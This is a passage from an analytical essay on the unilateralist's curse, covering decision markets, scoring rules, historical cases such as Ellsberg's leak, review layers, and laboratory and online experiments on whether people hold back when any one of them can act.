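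The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that Hanson's precautions also fail, because traders can themselves create a misleading link between a project's approval and the state of the economy. Suppose someone proposes a $500 million bronze bull in Times Square that would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that such a proposal passes only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for the contract on welfare with the bull. The higher price then gets the bull approved, which makes the belief self-confirming. Conversely, an economic stimulus could be rejected because its approval would suggest a coming crisis. The effect is strongest when individual traders know little about the economy, which is also when a market that combined their knowledge would be most useful.

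This argument shows that such beliefs could sustain themselves, but it doesn't show that they would often arise. The essay's best evidence comes from Ford. In the mid-2000s, the company ran markets on whether proposed car features would interest customers if tested. Features with low and middling market prices did much worse than those prices implied. Traders may have reasoned that any feature Ford thought good enough to test must have some appeal. But Ford didn't show all the features to customers and may have refunded some bets that seemed to have lost, which would also explain the pattern.

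Few organisations have let such markets govern them. Butter's *Futarchy today* (2024) lists MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation that measures success by the price of its own token, and describes markets for allocating funds at two others, Uniswap and Optimism. The essay on parasitic futarchy concedes that this approach may suit cryptocurrencies, whose value depends largely on confidence. For example, if traders think a bronze bull will raise a token's price, building it may do so. Even there, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to make a worthless proposal look valuable in the market, and concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals. Such cases are weak evidence of how a market would judge a project that affects the whole world.

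### Choosing at random

Refunds can also reward lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. Current forecasts put the chance of profit at 67% for solar and 40% for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is 33%. The company pays experts for improving a forecast only if it makes the investment that the forecast was about.

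If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they had nothing to add to the wind forecast. But if the expert corrects the solar forecast and falsely gives wind no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction. As Chen and colleagues note, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already shown that always choosing the best-looking action creates this incentive to lie.

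Chen and colleagues proved that experts have a strict incentive to be honest only if every action has some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. Suppose the company makes the better-looking investment 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and divides each payment by the probability of the investment it made. The expert's expected pay is then

0.99 × (score for the favourite / 0.99) + 0.01 × (score for the other / 0.01),

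which is just the sum of the two scores. The expert can't gain by changing which investment is the favourite, and the lie about wind now costs 0.32 points.

A company choosing between solar and wind can accept an occasional random choice in return for honest advice, but the same method is unreasonable when the project could be catastrophic. If a project would do $1 trillion of damage, a 1% chance of carrying it out costs $10 billion in expectation. A group that treated a hundred such projects this way would have a 63% chance of carrying out at least one. Reducing the chance to one in a million makes it safer to ask for forecasts, but the payments then have to be a million times larger in the rare case that the project is carried out. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, also doubts that people could commit themselves to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. If the draw selected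 that action, they would have every reason to back out, and experts who expected this could lie safely.

A little randomness doesn't correct misleading prices either. In the harvest example, if the government decided by coin toss in 5% of cases, spraying would still appear to reduce the harvest by 12.8, when it actually adds 10. The prices would favour spraying only if the government decided by coin toss in more than 58% of cases.

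An alternative is to let bets count only in the random cases and use the prices as advice in the rest. The essay on parasitic futarchy shows how this invites manipulation. Suppose two firms want a government contract, bets count 1% of the time, and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time. The worse firm can bid up its own price because it will almost always get its money back. It could put up nearly 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to profit. Anyone who knew the other firm was better would have to tie up just as much money to counter it, for a tiny chance of being paid. *Carroll Mechanisms (2026)* still describes decision-making by market as a hard problem.

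### The case for following the optimist

Hudson found a way to get honest forecasts without random choices. Two or more forecasters report what each action would lead to. The decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, which is the rule that causes the unilateralist's curse, and then takes the action that looks best. Each forecaster's payment is their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero.

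A forecaster gains nothing by steering the group towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict, because the others' scores rise too. If somebody exaggerates the value of a bad action, a rival can report the truth and profit when the group takes it. If all the others understate the value of the best action, one honest forecaster can get it chosen and profit from being right. But if the group averages the forecasts of three or more forecasters, one honest report may not raise the average enough to get the best action chosen. That action then stays untried, and nobody can profit by correcting the error.

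The strongest argument against a consensus rule is that a group that follows it may never learn that its sceptics were wrong, because their pessimism prevents the trial that would have shown it. For example, a rich sceptic can bet heavily that a new crop will fail, which keeps the price of a bet on its success so low that nobody plants it. Because the crop is never tried, the exchange refunds the sceptic, who loses neither money nor influence. A group that follows its optimists does run the trials, so over many decisions it will find out which of them to trust.

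Hudson's main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so the only danger is that they might lie. In a unilateralist situation, everybody is honest but may be mistaken, and paying the most optimistic nation to report its true belief about aerosols doesn't make that belief correct.

Whether following the optimist still makes sense depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a group of five considers projects that are worth either +1 or −1 per season for 20 seasons. Both kinds are equally common, and the members' estimates have standard normal errors. If the projects are reversible, the group learns after one season whether a project is bad and, if so, stops it. The table gives the average total value per project.

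| Approvals required | Group can stop after one season | Group can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the optimist decides) | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| 3 (majority) | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 5 (the pessimist decides) | 4.2 | 4.2 |

For reversible projects, letting the most optimistic member decide works as well as a majority vote, because a bad project does harm for only one season while a good one brings benefits for twenty. It works much better than a majority vote when the whole group is too pessimistic. If all five members underrate every project by one standard deviation, a majority vote approves only half of the good projects and averages 5.0, while letting the optimist decide averages 9.6.

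For irreversible projects, following the optimist would still gain 3.6 if the group had this bias, but would lose 5.2 if it didn't. The group would soon learn from reversible trials whether it had the bias. With an irreversible project, it has to guess before acting, and taking the optimist's money afterwards can't undo a bad guess.

Farmers can therefore let the most eager among them plant a new crop in one field, whatever the others expect, provided the crop can't spread. Scientists who disagree about publishing a dangerous virus's genetic sequence can't run a similar small trial first. Aerosols are an intermediate case. A nation could release a few kilograms to learn how the particles behave, at little risk to anyone, but that would not show how a full-scale release would affect the monsoon.

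## The case for leaving actors free

The ability to stop bad projects is useful only if people are willing to start them. David Hornbein's 2020 blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that many things already hold people back, and that another norm of restraint would slow progress overall. People copy those around them and stay loyal to their friends and tribe. Societies have executed, jailed and sued dissenters, but more often they withhold money, praise and promotion. Hornbein gives the most weight to the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything.

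Hornbein thinks that where caution matters, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone cause little of the trouble. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a project should say what harm it would do rather than appeal to a general rule about acting alone.

The unilateralist model can represent much of this. Suppose fear of punishment makes each of five actors hold back unless its estimate is at least two standard errors above zero, well over the best threshold of about 1.13. Each would launch an initiative worth +1 only 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one does is 58%, because the selection effect behind the curse makes up for their timidity. If all five then learn about the curse and raise their thresholds by another standard error, the chance falls to 11%. The extra caution prevents almost no harm, because even at the earlier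 threshold the chance that any of them would launch an initiative worth −1 was less than 1%.

Fear fits this picture better than difficulty does, because it makes people demand a better case before they act. Difficulty only reduces the number of people who can act, and it no longer does that once a technique is cheap and well known.

### The historical test

Bostrom and colleagues concede a good deal to this view. They "backtest" the principle of conformity by asking what would have happened if everyone had followed it in the past, and they admit the result might not have been better. Much of what people now call progress began with mavericks and dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues say the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. They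 call this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation".

Hornbein names more people, though some are poor examples of the curse. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands, but this was a trial he could have stopped. The curse involves an optimist who goes ahead, whereas the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov held back in 1983, when he judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and didn't report an attack.

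One reply is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. Ten successes worth 20 each and ninety failures worth −3 each add up to −70, even if people remember only the successes. But the historical record also leaves out good ideas that people kept to themselves out of fear, and it is hard to say which omission is larger.

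Defying authority may also have been a bad bet that happened to pay off. Luck could explain even centuries of success because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the bets may not have been independent. Everyone who defied authority for the sake of science was in effect betting that science and innovation would turn out well. If the bets were linked in this way, their success counts as roughly one win, which is weak evidence for or against the wisdom of defying authority.

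The best reply in "The Unilateralist's Curse" accepts the historical record at face value. The curse could be real and still have done good if scholars of past ages were so deferential that it brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level, as in the example of the five frightened actors. But the 2013 version acknowledges that where people are still too deferential, removing only the curse could make things worse, because nothing would then offset their deference.

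The case for leaving actors free therefore depends heavily on whether the old deference has gone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may largely have gone in science, because scientists now win honours for being original and for being first. That is plausible for a researcher with a striking result to publish, but much less so for an official with a secret.

### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

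*The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019) describes how Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, leaked a secret 47-volume history of American involvement in Vietnam that he had helped write. The Defense Department had made only fifteen copies. Ellsberg read the whole study in 1969, turned more firmly against the war, and began photocopying it. He urged Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to read it, and gave excerpts to several antiwar members of Congress, none of whom agreed to release the study. In March 1971 he gave the copies to a reporter at The New York Times, which began publishing in June.

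Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people with access to the Pentagon Papers thought a leak would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those able to leak them, he would have expected to lose, so under the principle of conformity he should have kept quiet. They suggest he might have won an imagined vote that included outsiders.

Polls from the time give this suggestion some support. Gallup (2021) reports that in late June 1971, 57% of American adults had heard about the articles. Of these, 58% thought the newspapers were right to publish and 29% thought they were wrong. *The Polls* (1971) describes a Harris survey in which 58% agreed that a democracy has to tell people the truth about how it got into the war, but 70% agreed that newspapers should not publish such documents if there was any doubt about national security. Many people apparently approved because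 they didn't think these particular papers were dangerous.

Both polls also came after publication, and before it Ellsberg could only have guessed at the result.

Even in hindsight, the value of the Pentagon Papers leak is hard to judge. Elbridge Durbrow, a former ambassador to Vietnam, said it had revealed code names and made it harder to have confidential talks with allies. But the government failed to convince either trial judge that publication would seriously damage national security, and the Supreme Court let the newspapers continue by six votes to three. The leak also had effects that nobody could have estimated in 1971. It led the White House to set up a secret unit, two of whose members later planned the Watergate burglary, and the cover-up of that burglary led to President Nixon's resignation.

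Ellsberg's case supports Hornbein's point that existing inhibitions can be strong. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg with theft and espionage, and a judge dismissed the charges only after learning of government misconduct, including a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The threat of prison would have kept many of his colleagues silent whatever they thought of the war, so their silence was weak evidence against leaking.

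Suppose fourteen other people could have leaked the study. If each had acted freely on a judgement that was right 75% of the time, their silence would have multiplied the odds that leaking was a bad idea by 3^14, or nearly five million. But if fear had left each with only a 5% chance of leaking it if that was a good idea and a 1% chance if it was a bad one, their silence would have multiplied those odds by only (0.99/0.95)^14, or about 1.8. Ellsberg also had another reason to give their silence little weight, because as far as he knew, nobody else had both read the whole study and worked in Vietnam.

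### Did the dissenters disagree about facts?

A commenter on Hornbein's post objects that the model doesn't describe cases like Galileo's or the Pentagon Papers, because it assumes that everybody wants the same thing. The Church had different values from Galileo's modern admirers, and most of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Galileo and also question whether many other people could have done what he did.

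The objection is plainly right about two more of Hornbein's examples. Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis. The people who opposed them hadn't made an honest mistake about the value of a rescue, and their opposition gave Tubman and Schindler no reason to doubt themselves.

Ellsberg's case involved disagreement about both values and facts. According to a 1971 profile reprinted by Kobrick, his change of mind began with the futility of the war and the lies told in its defence, not with its immorality. He argued that intelligence estimates had been remarkably accurate, and that presidents overruled them because none wanted to be the one who lost Indochina. If he was right, the dispute over the war was mainly about the priorities of those in charge. But the dispute over the leak also involved facts. Ellsberg thought that the executive branch was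 determined not to learn from its own study, and that only outsiders could therefore change the policy. A colleague who hated the war as much as he did could have disagreed, or could have feared that the leak would harm the peace negotiations.

Even when people disagree about values, one person still decides for everybody, as the keenest country does in Weitzman's model. Ellsberg would have needed a reason why his values should prevail over his colleagues', and the best one was that the public had a right to judge the war for itself.

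Deference can also help groups that do harm. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of crime bosses that any member could destroy by pulling out. If the bosses sincerely believed they served the common good and deferred to one another, the cartel would last longer. Officials can likewise protect a bad policy by deferring to one another about whether to reveal a shared secret.

### When later checks do the work

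Ellsberg could not publish the Pentagon Papers in the Times by himself, and the newspaper had them for three months before printing anything. Armstrong bases a general argument for leaving actors free on later checks like this one. One example is a malaria researcher who passes a doubtful molecule along for others to check. Another is the market. Most business ideas that the majority thinks worthless probably are worthless, which is a useful warning to entrepreneurs, but society still benefits from entrepreneurship because it gains from the few ideas that succeed. Courts, politics and academia also get useful results from biased people by setting them against each other.

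Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, show how independence and checking can work together. In their rough picture of a market economy, a project needs the approval of all n people in a firm, but only one of m firms has to accept it. If each person approves with probability p, the project goes ahead with probability

1 − (1 − p^n)^m.

With three firms of two people each, and the usual normally distributed errors, 97.5% of projects worth +1 go ahead, as do 7.4% of projects worth −1. A single decision-maker would accept 84% and 16% respectively. Sah and Stiglitz find that enough layers of this kind would sort projects perfectly, and that only the cost of reviewing prevents it.

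A two-stage calculation shows when optimism at the start does no harm. Five researchers consider projects that are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. In one version any researcher can put a project forward, and in the other a majority has to agree. Independent reviewers may then check the project before it can affect anyone. The table gives the average value per project.

| Later check | Any one of five can put it forward | A majority of five must agree |
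|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.469 |
| One reviewer | 0.375 | 0.405 |
| Majority vote of five reviewers | 0.475 | 0.469 |

With five reviewers, the optimistic start is slightly better. 58% of the bad projects reach review, but the reviewers pass only 3% of those, so fewer than 2% of bad projects get through both stages. A cautious start would cut that to 0.1% but would also lose about 3% of the good projects. With only one reviewer, the cautious start is better.

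More generally, suppose that switching from a cautious start to an optimistic one puts forward an extra share G of the good projects and an extra share B of the bad ones. Let the later check pass good projects with probability g and bad ones with probability b, and let a bad project do L times as much harm as a good one does good. If the two kinds are equally common, the switch is worthwhile when

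b/g < G/(L × B).

In the example, G is 0.031 and B is 0.547, so with L at 1 the ratio b/g has to be below 0.057. Five reviewers meet this condition, with a ratio of 0.032, but a single reviewer does not, with a ratio of 0.19. If bad projects do more than about 1.8 times as much harm and are no easier to recognise, five reviewers are not enough either. Adding a second independent panel of five raises the limit on harm from about 1.8 times to about 55 times. For the same reason, a long series of drug trials can make up for a great deal of early optimism.

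The review must also come before the harm. If just a tenth of a bad project's harm occurs before the five reviewers see it, the optimistic start averages 0.447 and the cautious start averages 0.467.

Armstrong names three kinds of case in which people should still worry about the curse, and one of these conditions fails in each. One kind involves extreme but rare losses, where L is enormous and the usual checks are not designed for losses that large. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous answered their critics with internal reviews, reviews by colleagues who shared their priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These may be adequate for ordinary research, but reviewers who share the researchers' outlook are likely to share their errors, and a virus can escape during the work.

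A weak regulator's later check lets bad projects through almost as readily as good ones, as happened with leaded petrol. A company that knows its regulator is corrupt, or too close to the industry, has to exercise the caution that the regulator doesn't.

New technologies often face no later check. Armstrong is concerned about large technology companies, which can release a product to a huge number of people at once. If the product is popular but harms a large group, such as by automating a whole profession, governments are unlikely to remove it afterwards. He thinks smaller companies have less reason to worry, because regulators can more easily deal with their products later. In 2016 he placed future AI, but not the AI of the time, in all three categories.

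### The bureaucrat's curse

Later checks can also do harm if every reviewer can stop a project, because the most pessimistic reviewer then decides. In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this blocking case the "bureaucrat's curse", a term he credits to Nick Beckstead. MacAskill was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has, and he thought its members were too cautious on the whole.

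He had seen something close to the bureaucrat's curse among people who had no formal veto. Someone with a plan asks for feedback, one adviser objects strongly, and going ahead then feels irresponsible even when it would be right. In the worst cases, people cited the unilateralist's curse as a reason for organisations not to compete, as if each should have a monopoly. His remedy is to follow the median view.

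Dropping a project after a single strong objection can be reasonable if there are few advisers. Suppose an adviser objects strongly only when their own estimate is below −1. With five advisers, at least one will object strongly to a project worth +1 in 11% of cases, and to a project worth −1 in 97% of cases. With twenty advisers, the figure for the good project rises to 37%. Someone who keeps asking for more opinions and gives up at the first strong objection will therefore abandon many good plans.

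Blame makes the problem worse. MacAskill points out that people criticise those who act and make mistakes, but rarely criticise anyone for not founding an organisation that should have existed. An adviser therefore risks much less blame by wrongly stopping a good project than by wrongly approving a bad one.

MacAskill also supports Hornbein's view that well-meaning people are a small part of the danger. The harmful projects he had heard about tended to come from people who wanted power or didn't care what others thought, and a norm of restraint would not have stopped them. He thought the movement was managing the risk of harm fairly well. Six months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury eventually convicted its founder, one of the movement's largest donors, of fraud. The fraud fits MacAskill's account of where harm comes from better than his view that the movement was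 managing the risk.

Censorship can also be unilateral. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Davis, 2020) considers a forum where several people read each post before publication and any of them can block it. An author who publishes against everyone's advice acts unilaterally, but so does a reader who blocks a post that all the others think harmless. Davis suspected that some people who invoked the curse to justify censorship were really protecting an interest group's power.

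Davis suggests letting readers vote on posts after publication instead, so that a harmful post quickly loses its audience. Commenters replied that this comes too late if the post reveals someone's home address, and that experts may recognise a danger that ordinary voters miss. One commenter proposed that the people who read posts in advance should vote on them, so that posts are still checked before publication but the most pessimistic reader no longer decides alone.

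Another commenter noted that a veto may not stop the action. A state that vetoes a United Nations resolution often can't prevent other states from acting without the resolution, and if one forum blocks a post, its author can usually publish it on another. The most pessimistic person therefore decides the outcome only when nobody can bypass the veto.

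## Do people hold back unprompted? The experiments

Whether a norm of restraint helps depends on what people do without one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* holds that people already defer too much, while the curse Bostrom and colleagues describe arises only when people act on their own estimates. Real cases rarely show which view is right, because nobody knows the initiative's true value. In an experiment, the researcher sets that value and can count people's mistakes.

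*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. It covers eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and in others, members of the public played games for money. In every case, any one group member could make a risky event happen, and the group members had the same goal but different information.

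Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often acted when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, which is close to the naive rule. But people also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result, so some declined to act even when acting looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often, except when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

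### A game with two boxes

The fifth experiment was a game simple enough to solve exactly. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, rebuilt it as a computer simulation for a Santa Fe Institute course. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open B if any member chooses B, and otherwise opens A. Each player gets a private signal that points to one of the boxes, with a strength (its chance of being right) between 51% and 100%. Before seeing the signal, each player sets a threshold, and chooses B only if the signal points to B and is at least that strong.

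To find the best threshold, treat the strength as evenly spread between 50% and 100%. A player with threshold t then holds back with probability t² if the prize is in B and t(2 − t) if it is in A. Now take a player whose signal points to B with strength exactly t. This player's choice matters only if the other n − 1 players all hold back, and at the best threshold the two boxes are equally likely in that case:

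t × (t²)^(n−1) = (1 − t) × [t(2 − t)]^(n−1),

which simplifies to

t/(1 − t) = [(2 − t)/t]^(n−1).

The solution is 50% for a lone player, 67% for two players and 74% for three. With forty players it is 96%, so a player should choose B only when almost certain.

Baldava's simulated players have thresholds that vary widely around an average. Baldava estimated the average and the spread from Lewis and colleagues' data. The estimates are rough, but they show the pattern. The table gives the chance that a group wrongly opens B when the prize is in A and worth one cent.

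| Players | Best threshold | Average simulated threshold | Wrong openings at the best threshold | Wrong openings by simulated players | Wrong openings under the naive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 19% | 21% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 12% | 54% | 94% |
| 40 | 96% | 77% | 6% | 95% | over 99.9% |

In a group of three, the average player holds back about as much as a perfect reasoner would. But the threshold for acting rises by only 0.025 percentage points with each added player. People in this game seem to want a reasonably strong signal however many others are playing, which happens to be about right for a group of three, rather than instinctively discounting their signal to allow for the other players.

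The size of the prize affected the players more. Raising it from one cent to a dollar raises their average threshold in the simulation by 4.4 points. A perfect reasoner would not change their threshold, because the group loses the same prize whichever box it wrongly opens. In a group of three, the extra caution cuts wrong openings from 21% to 16%, but the group misses a prize in B 28% of the time, up from 21%. In a group of forty, where the players need much more caution, it only cuts wrong openings from 95% to 89%.

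So the dislike of responsibility is a poor substitute for discounting. The discount should grow with the number of people who could act, but this dislike grows with the stakes instead. It may even weaken in large groups, since people tend to feel less responsible for something many others could also have done.

According to Baldava, one of the main remedies Lewis and colleagues suggest is limiting how many people can act. If only three of the forty players could choose B, the rate of wrong openings would fall from 95% to 21%. Three players would miss about a fifth of the prizes in B, while forty almost never miss one, but the overall error rate would still fall from 47% to 21%.

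Playing for a dollar is very different from risking a pandemic. If people feel more responsible as the stakes rise, a government considering aerosols might hold back far more than these players did. The scenario studies with policymakers and doctors partly answer this objection, but their participants didn't have to live with the results of their choices. The players in the games also knew how many others could act, whereas a scientist with an unexpected result may not think about who else has found it, and so may never ask why those people have kept quiet.

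### Cursed equilibrium

Caviola, a co-author, lists the paper under a different subtitle, "Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning". The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin had already proposed a theory of the failure in 2005, in *Cursed Equilibrium*, named after the winner's curse. In their theory, people correctly predict how often others will act but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know.

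A number χ (the Greek letter chi), between zero and one, measures how cursed a player is. The player's belief about the others is a mixture of the truth and an average:

believed chance that the others hold back in a given state = χ × (their average chance of holding back) + (1 − χ) × (their true chance in that state).

At χ = 0 the player is fully rational. At χ = 1 the player thinks the others are equally likely to hold back no matter which box has the prize, and so infers nothing when they do.

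Suppose two of three players follow the naive rule, and the third has a signal that implies a 70% chance that the prize is in B. The other two will both hold back 56% of the time if the prize is in A, but only 6% of the time if it is in B. If they both hold back, the chance that the prize is in B is therefore 21%. A fully cursed player would still put it at 70% and choose B. A half-cursed player (χ = 0.5) would put it at 45% and hold back.

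If everybody in the box game is equally cursed, full cursedness produces the naive rule. Half-cursedness has a neat effect. The condition for the threshold becomes

t/(1 − t) = [(2 − t)/t]^((n−1)/2),

so each player behaves like a rational player who faces half as many others. In a group of three, that lowers the threshold from 74% to 67%. In a group of forty it lowers it only from 96% to 93%, which is still far above the 77% in Baldava's simulation.

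No single value of χ fits both group sizes. A value of about 0.65 would explain the threshold of 77% among forty players, but it implies 63% among three, where Baldava's estimate is 76%. Cursed equilibrium therefore explains why people discount too little in large groups, but something else must make people in small groups more careful than it predicts. The dislike of responsibility that Lewis and colleagues found is an obvious candidate.

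Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, had people vote alongside computers whose voting rules they knew. When participants had to work out what the computers' votes would mean if their own vote decided the outcome, between 50% and 80% of them voted badly, depending on how much feedback they got. They were much better at drawing the right conclusion from votes they had actually seen, so the trouble came from having to imagine the votes.

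This is encouraging for efforts to reduce the curse, because a nation that struggles to reason about what it would mean if the other nineteen had all declined may still respond sensibly to nineteen letters declining. It also helps explain why the curse is worst when actors work in secret and have only hypothetical refusals to learn from.

### Jurors who give up their veto

A jury that must be unanimous to convict is an example of the blocking case. Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted that some jurors would give up their veto and vote to convict despite evidence of innocence.

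*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested whether people do this, using groups of three and six. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey replaced guilt and innocence with two jars holding different mixtures of coloured balls. Each player drew one ball, which pointed to the right jar 70% of the time, and then voted. When players can't discuss the case first, theory predicts that those whose ball points to innocence will still vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. In the experiment, they did so about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six.

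Small groups thus gave up their vetoes slightly too often and larger groups not often enough. As in the box game, people adjusted to the size of the group less than they should have, but the adjustment still helped a lot. The following figures are for groups of six and assume that players whose ball points to guilt always vote to convict. Such a group would acquit a guilty defendant 88% of the time if everyone followed their own evidence, 64% at the rates people actually voted, and 48% at the rates theory predicts. Because the players convicted fewer innocent defendants than perfect reasoners would have, their overall error rate was 35%, close to the best rate of 34% and well below the 44% that results when everyone follows their own evidence.

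That calculation also helps explain why the theory predicts the group's decisions less well than individuals' votes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes this difference, but cites the study as evidence that individuals follow the subtle logic of unanimity. The theory predicts that six jurors will wrongly convict 19% of the time. At the voting rates in the experiment, they would do so less than 7% of the time, because each juror was modestly less willing to convict than the theory predicts, and the effect multiplies across six votes.

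The jury results are the best evidence that people can discount unprompted, but they are weaker evidence that people will do so in an unfamiliar situation. The players voted in many rounds of the same game and knew exactly how reliable everyone's evidence was, so they could find a good strategy by trial and error. Someone deciding for the first time whether to publish a dangerous result has no earlier rounds to learn from.

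Letting people talk reduces the need for such reasoning. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* cites experiments by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv as further support for strategic voting. In their 2011 study, when groups could not communicate, their results depended on the voting rule, much as theory predicts. When members could talk before voting, they mostly told the truth, the groups made better decisions, and the choice of rule mattered much less. But laboratory players risk nothing by revealing what they know, while the scientists in the HIV example can't consult widely without releasing the secret.

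### What oil companies learned

Oil companies have had to make the same correction with large sums at stake. Kenneth Hendricks, Joris Pinkse and Robert Porter (2003) studied federal auctions of unexplored offshore tracts between 1954 and 1970, comparing the bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. They found that the bids were consistent with companies understanding the winner's curse and allowing for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* calls this "impressively rational behaviour".

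The finding is consistent with the story of Atlantic Refining's overbidding, because an industry can be roughly right on average while individual firms are still learning. It is also evidence against the idea that people are incapable of the reasoning. At least some organisations can approach what theory recommends when they have money, specialists and repeated auctions.

A well-known bargaining game shows that feedback alone does not guarantee this. A company is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and will accept any offer that is at least that high. If the buyer offers $60, the owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. When the offer is accepted, the company is therefore worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Every positive offer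 loses money on average for the same reason, so the best offer is $0.

Most people nevertheless offer between $50 and $75, and in repeated versions very few learn to stop within twenty rounds. The feedback is quick but noisy, because a bad offer often makes a profit by luck. Gary Charness and Dan Levin (2009) turned the game into a problem for one person, with no owner to outwit, and people still made the mistake. People seem to struggle to work out what they would learn from a future event, not specifically to read other people's minds.

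Altruists get worse feedback than either group. An oil company usually learns within a few years whether a lease will produce oil, but if a nation sprays aerosols, scientists may argue for decades about which droughts the spraying caused. The oil industry's record therefore shows what is possible under favourable conditions that most unilateralist situations lack.

### Games with a free driver

In the box and jury games, all the players want the same result. Economists have also tested what happens when players want different results, using Weitzman's model, in which the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone. In this game, the player who wants the most cooling isn't mistaken and so has no reason to discount their own judgment. The experiments test whether concern for the others is enough to make that player choose less cooling than they want.

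People mostly do not hold back unprompted. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Anna Abatayo, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues (2020) had people play countries with different preferred temperatures. The groups produced more geoengineering than was collectively best and earned less as a result, as Weitzman had predicted.

They then let players undo one another's cooling, so countries that wanted less could counter those that wanted more. Players spent money pushing the temperature in opposite directions, which led to heavy losses and very unequal earnings. The damage was greater with many countries than with two. Bostrom and colleagues had warned that actors who disagree could waste resources in this way, and these players did so even though they could all see what the others wanted.

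Side payments look more promising in theory. In the earlier example, five countries prefer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of aerosols, and each loses 0.75 for every unit above its preferred level and 0.25 for every unit below it. If the keenest country cuts the level from 10 to 1, it loses 2.25 and the other four together gain 24. They could pay it several times its loss and still be much better off. But each of the four benefits from the cut whether or not it contributes, so each would like the others to pay.

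*Governing Climate Geoengineering: Side Payments Are Not Enough* (2023), a follow-up by Riccardo Ghidoni and several of the same researchers, tested such payments and found them insufficient. Even with a gain this large to share, a group can't rely on paying its keenest member to hold back. This strengthens the case for agreeing on a binding rule in advance, although the rule also has to hold when that member wants to leave.

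The players in these games were strangers who would go home after an hour or two, whereas a government that sprays against its neighbours' wishes has to trade with them afterwards and may fear their armies. That difference could matter a good deal. The results are a guide to how far concern for others restrains the free driver when nothing else does.

### The button on LessWrong

An informal trial on the web forum LessWrong had lower stakes but much larger groups. On 26 September each year, some of the forum's users commemorate Stanislav Petrov's decision not to report the false missile alarm. In 2019 the site's administrators marked the day by sending secret codes to 125 users, any one of whom could take down the front page for 24 hours, and nobody did.

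In 2020 the administrators sent codes to 270 users, and the page went down after one user was tricked into entering a code. Someone posing as an administrator had told the user that several people had to enter their codes to keep the site up. In 2021 LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum each gave 100 users codes that could take down the other forum's page, and both sites stayed up all day.

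Over the three years, one person out of 595 code-holders took down a page (some people may have held codes more than once). Even this impressive level of individual restraint is inadequate for a large group. If each code-holder independently has a one-in-595 chance of using the code, the chance of losing the page is 19% for a group of 125, 37% for a group of 270, and 81% for a group of 1,000.

As a test of discounting, however, the button has a serious flaw. Nearly everyone who held a code knew that using it would be wrong, because the administrators had said so and the point of the day was to refrain. The curse arises from honest disagreement, and there was little of it here. Most of the 125 people who held back in 2019 probably never had a favourable estimate to overrule. The trial mainly measured whether the administrators had chosen trustworthy people, who also knew that the community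 would learn their names if they used the codes.

The 2020 case, in which a user accidentally took down the page, comes closest to the unilateralist's curse. The user shared everyone else's goal but had a false belief about what the code would do, and acted on it alone. Asking why none of the other 269 users had mentioned such a message might have exposed the trick. Requiring two people to enter their codes before the page went down might also have helped, since the impostor would have had to deceive both of them.

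## Real cases: did restraint hold?

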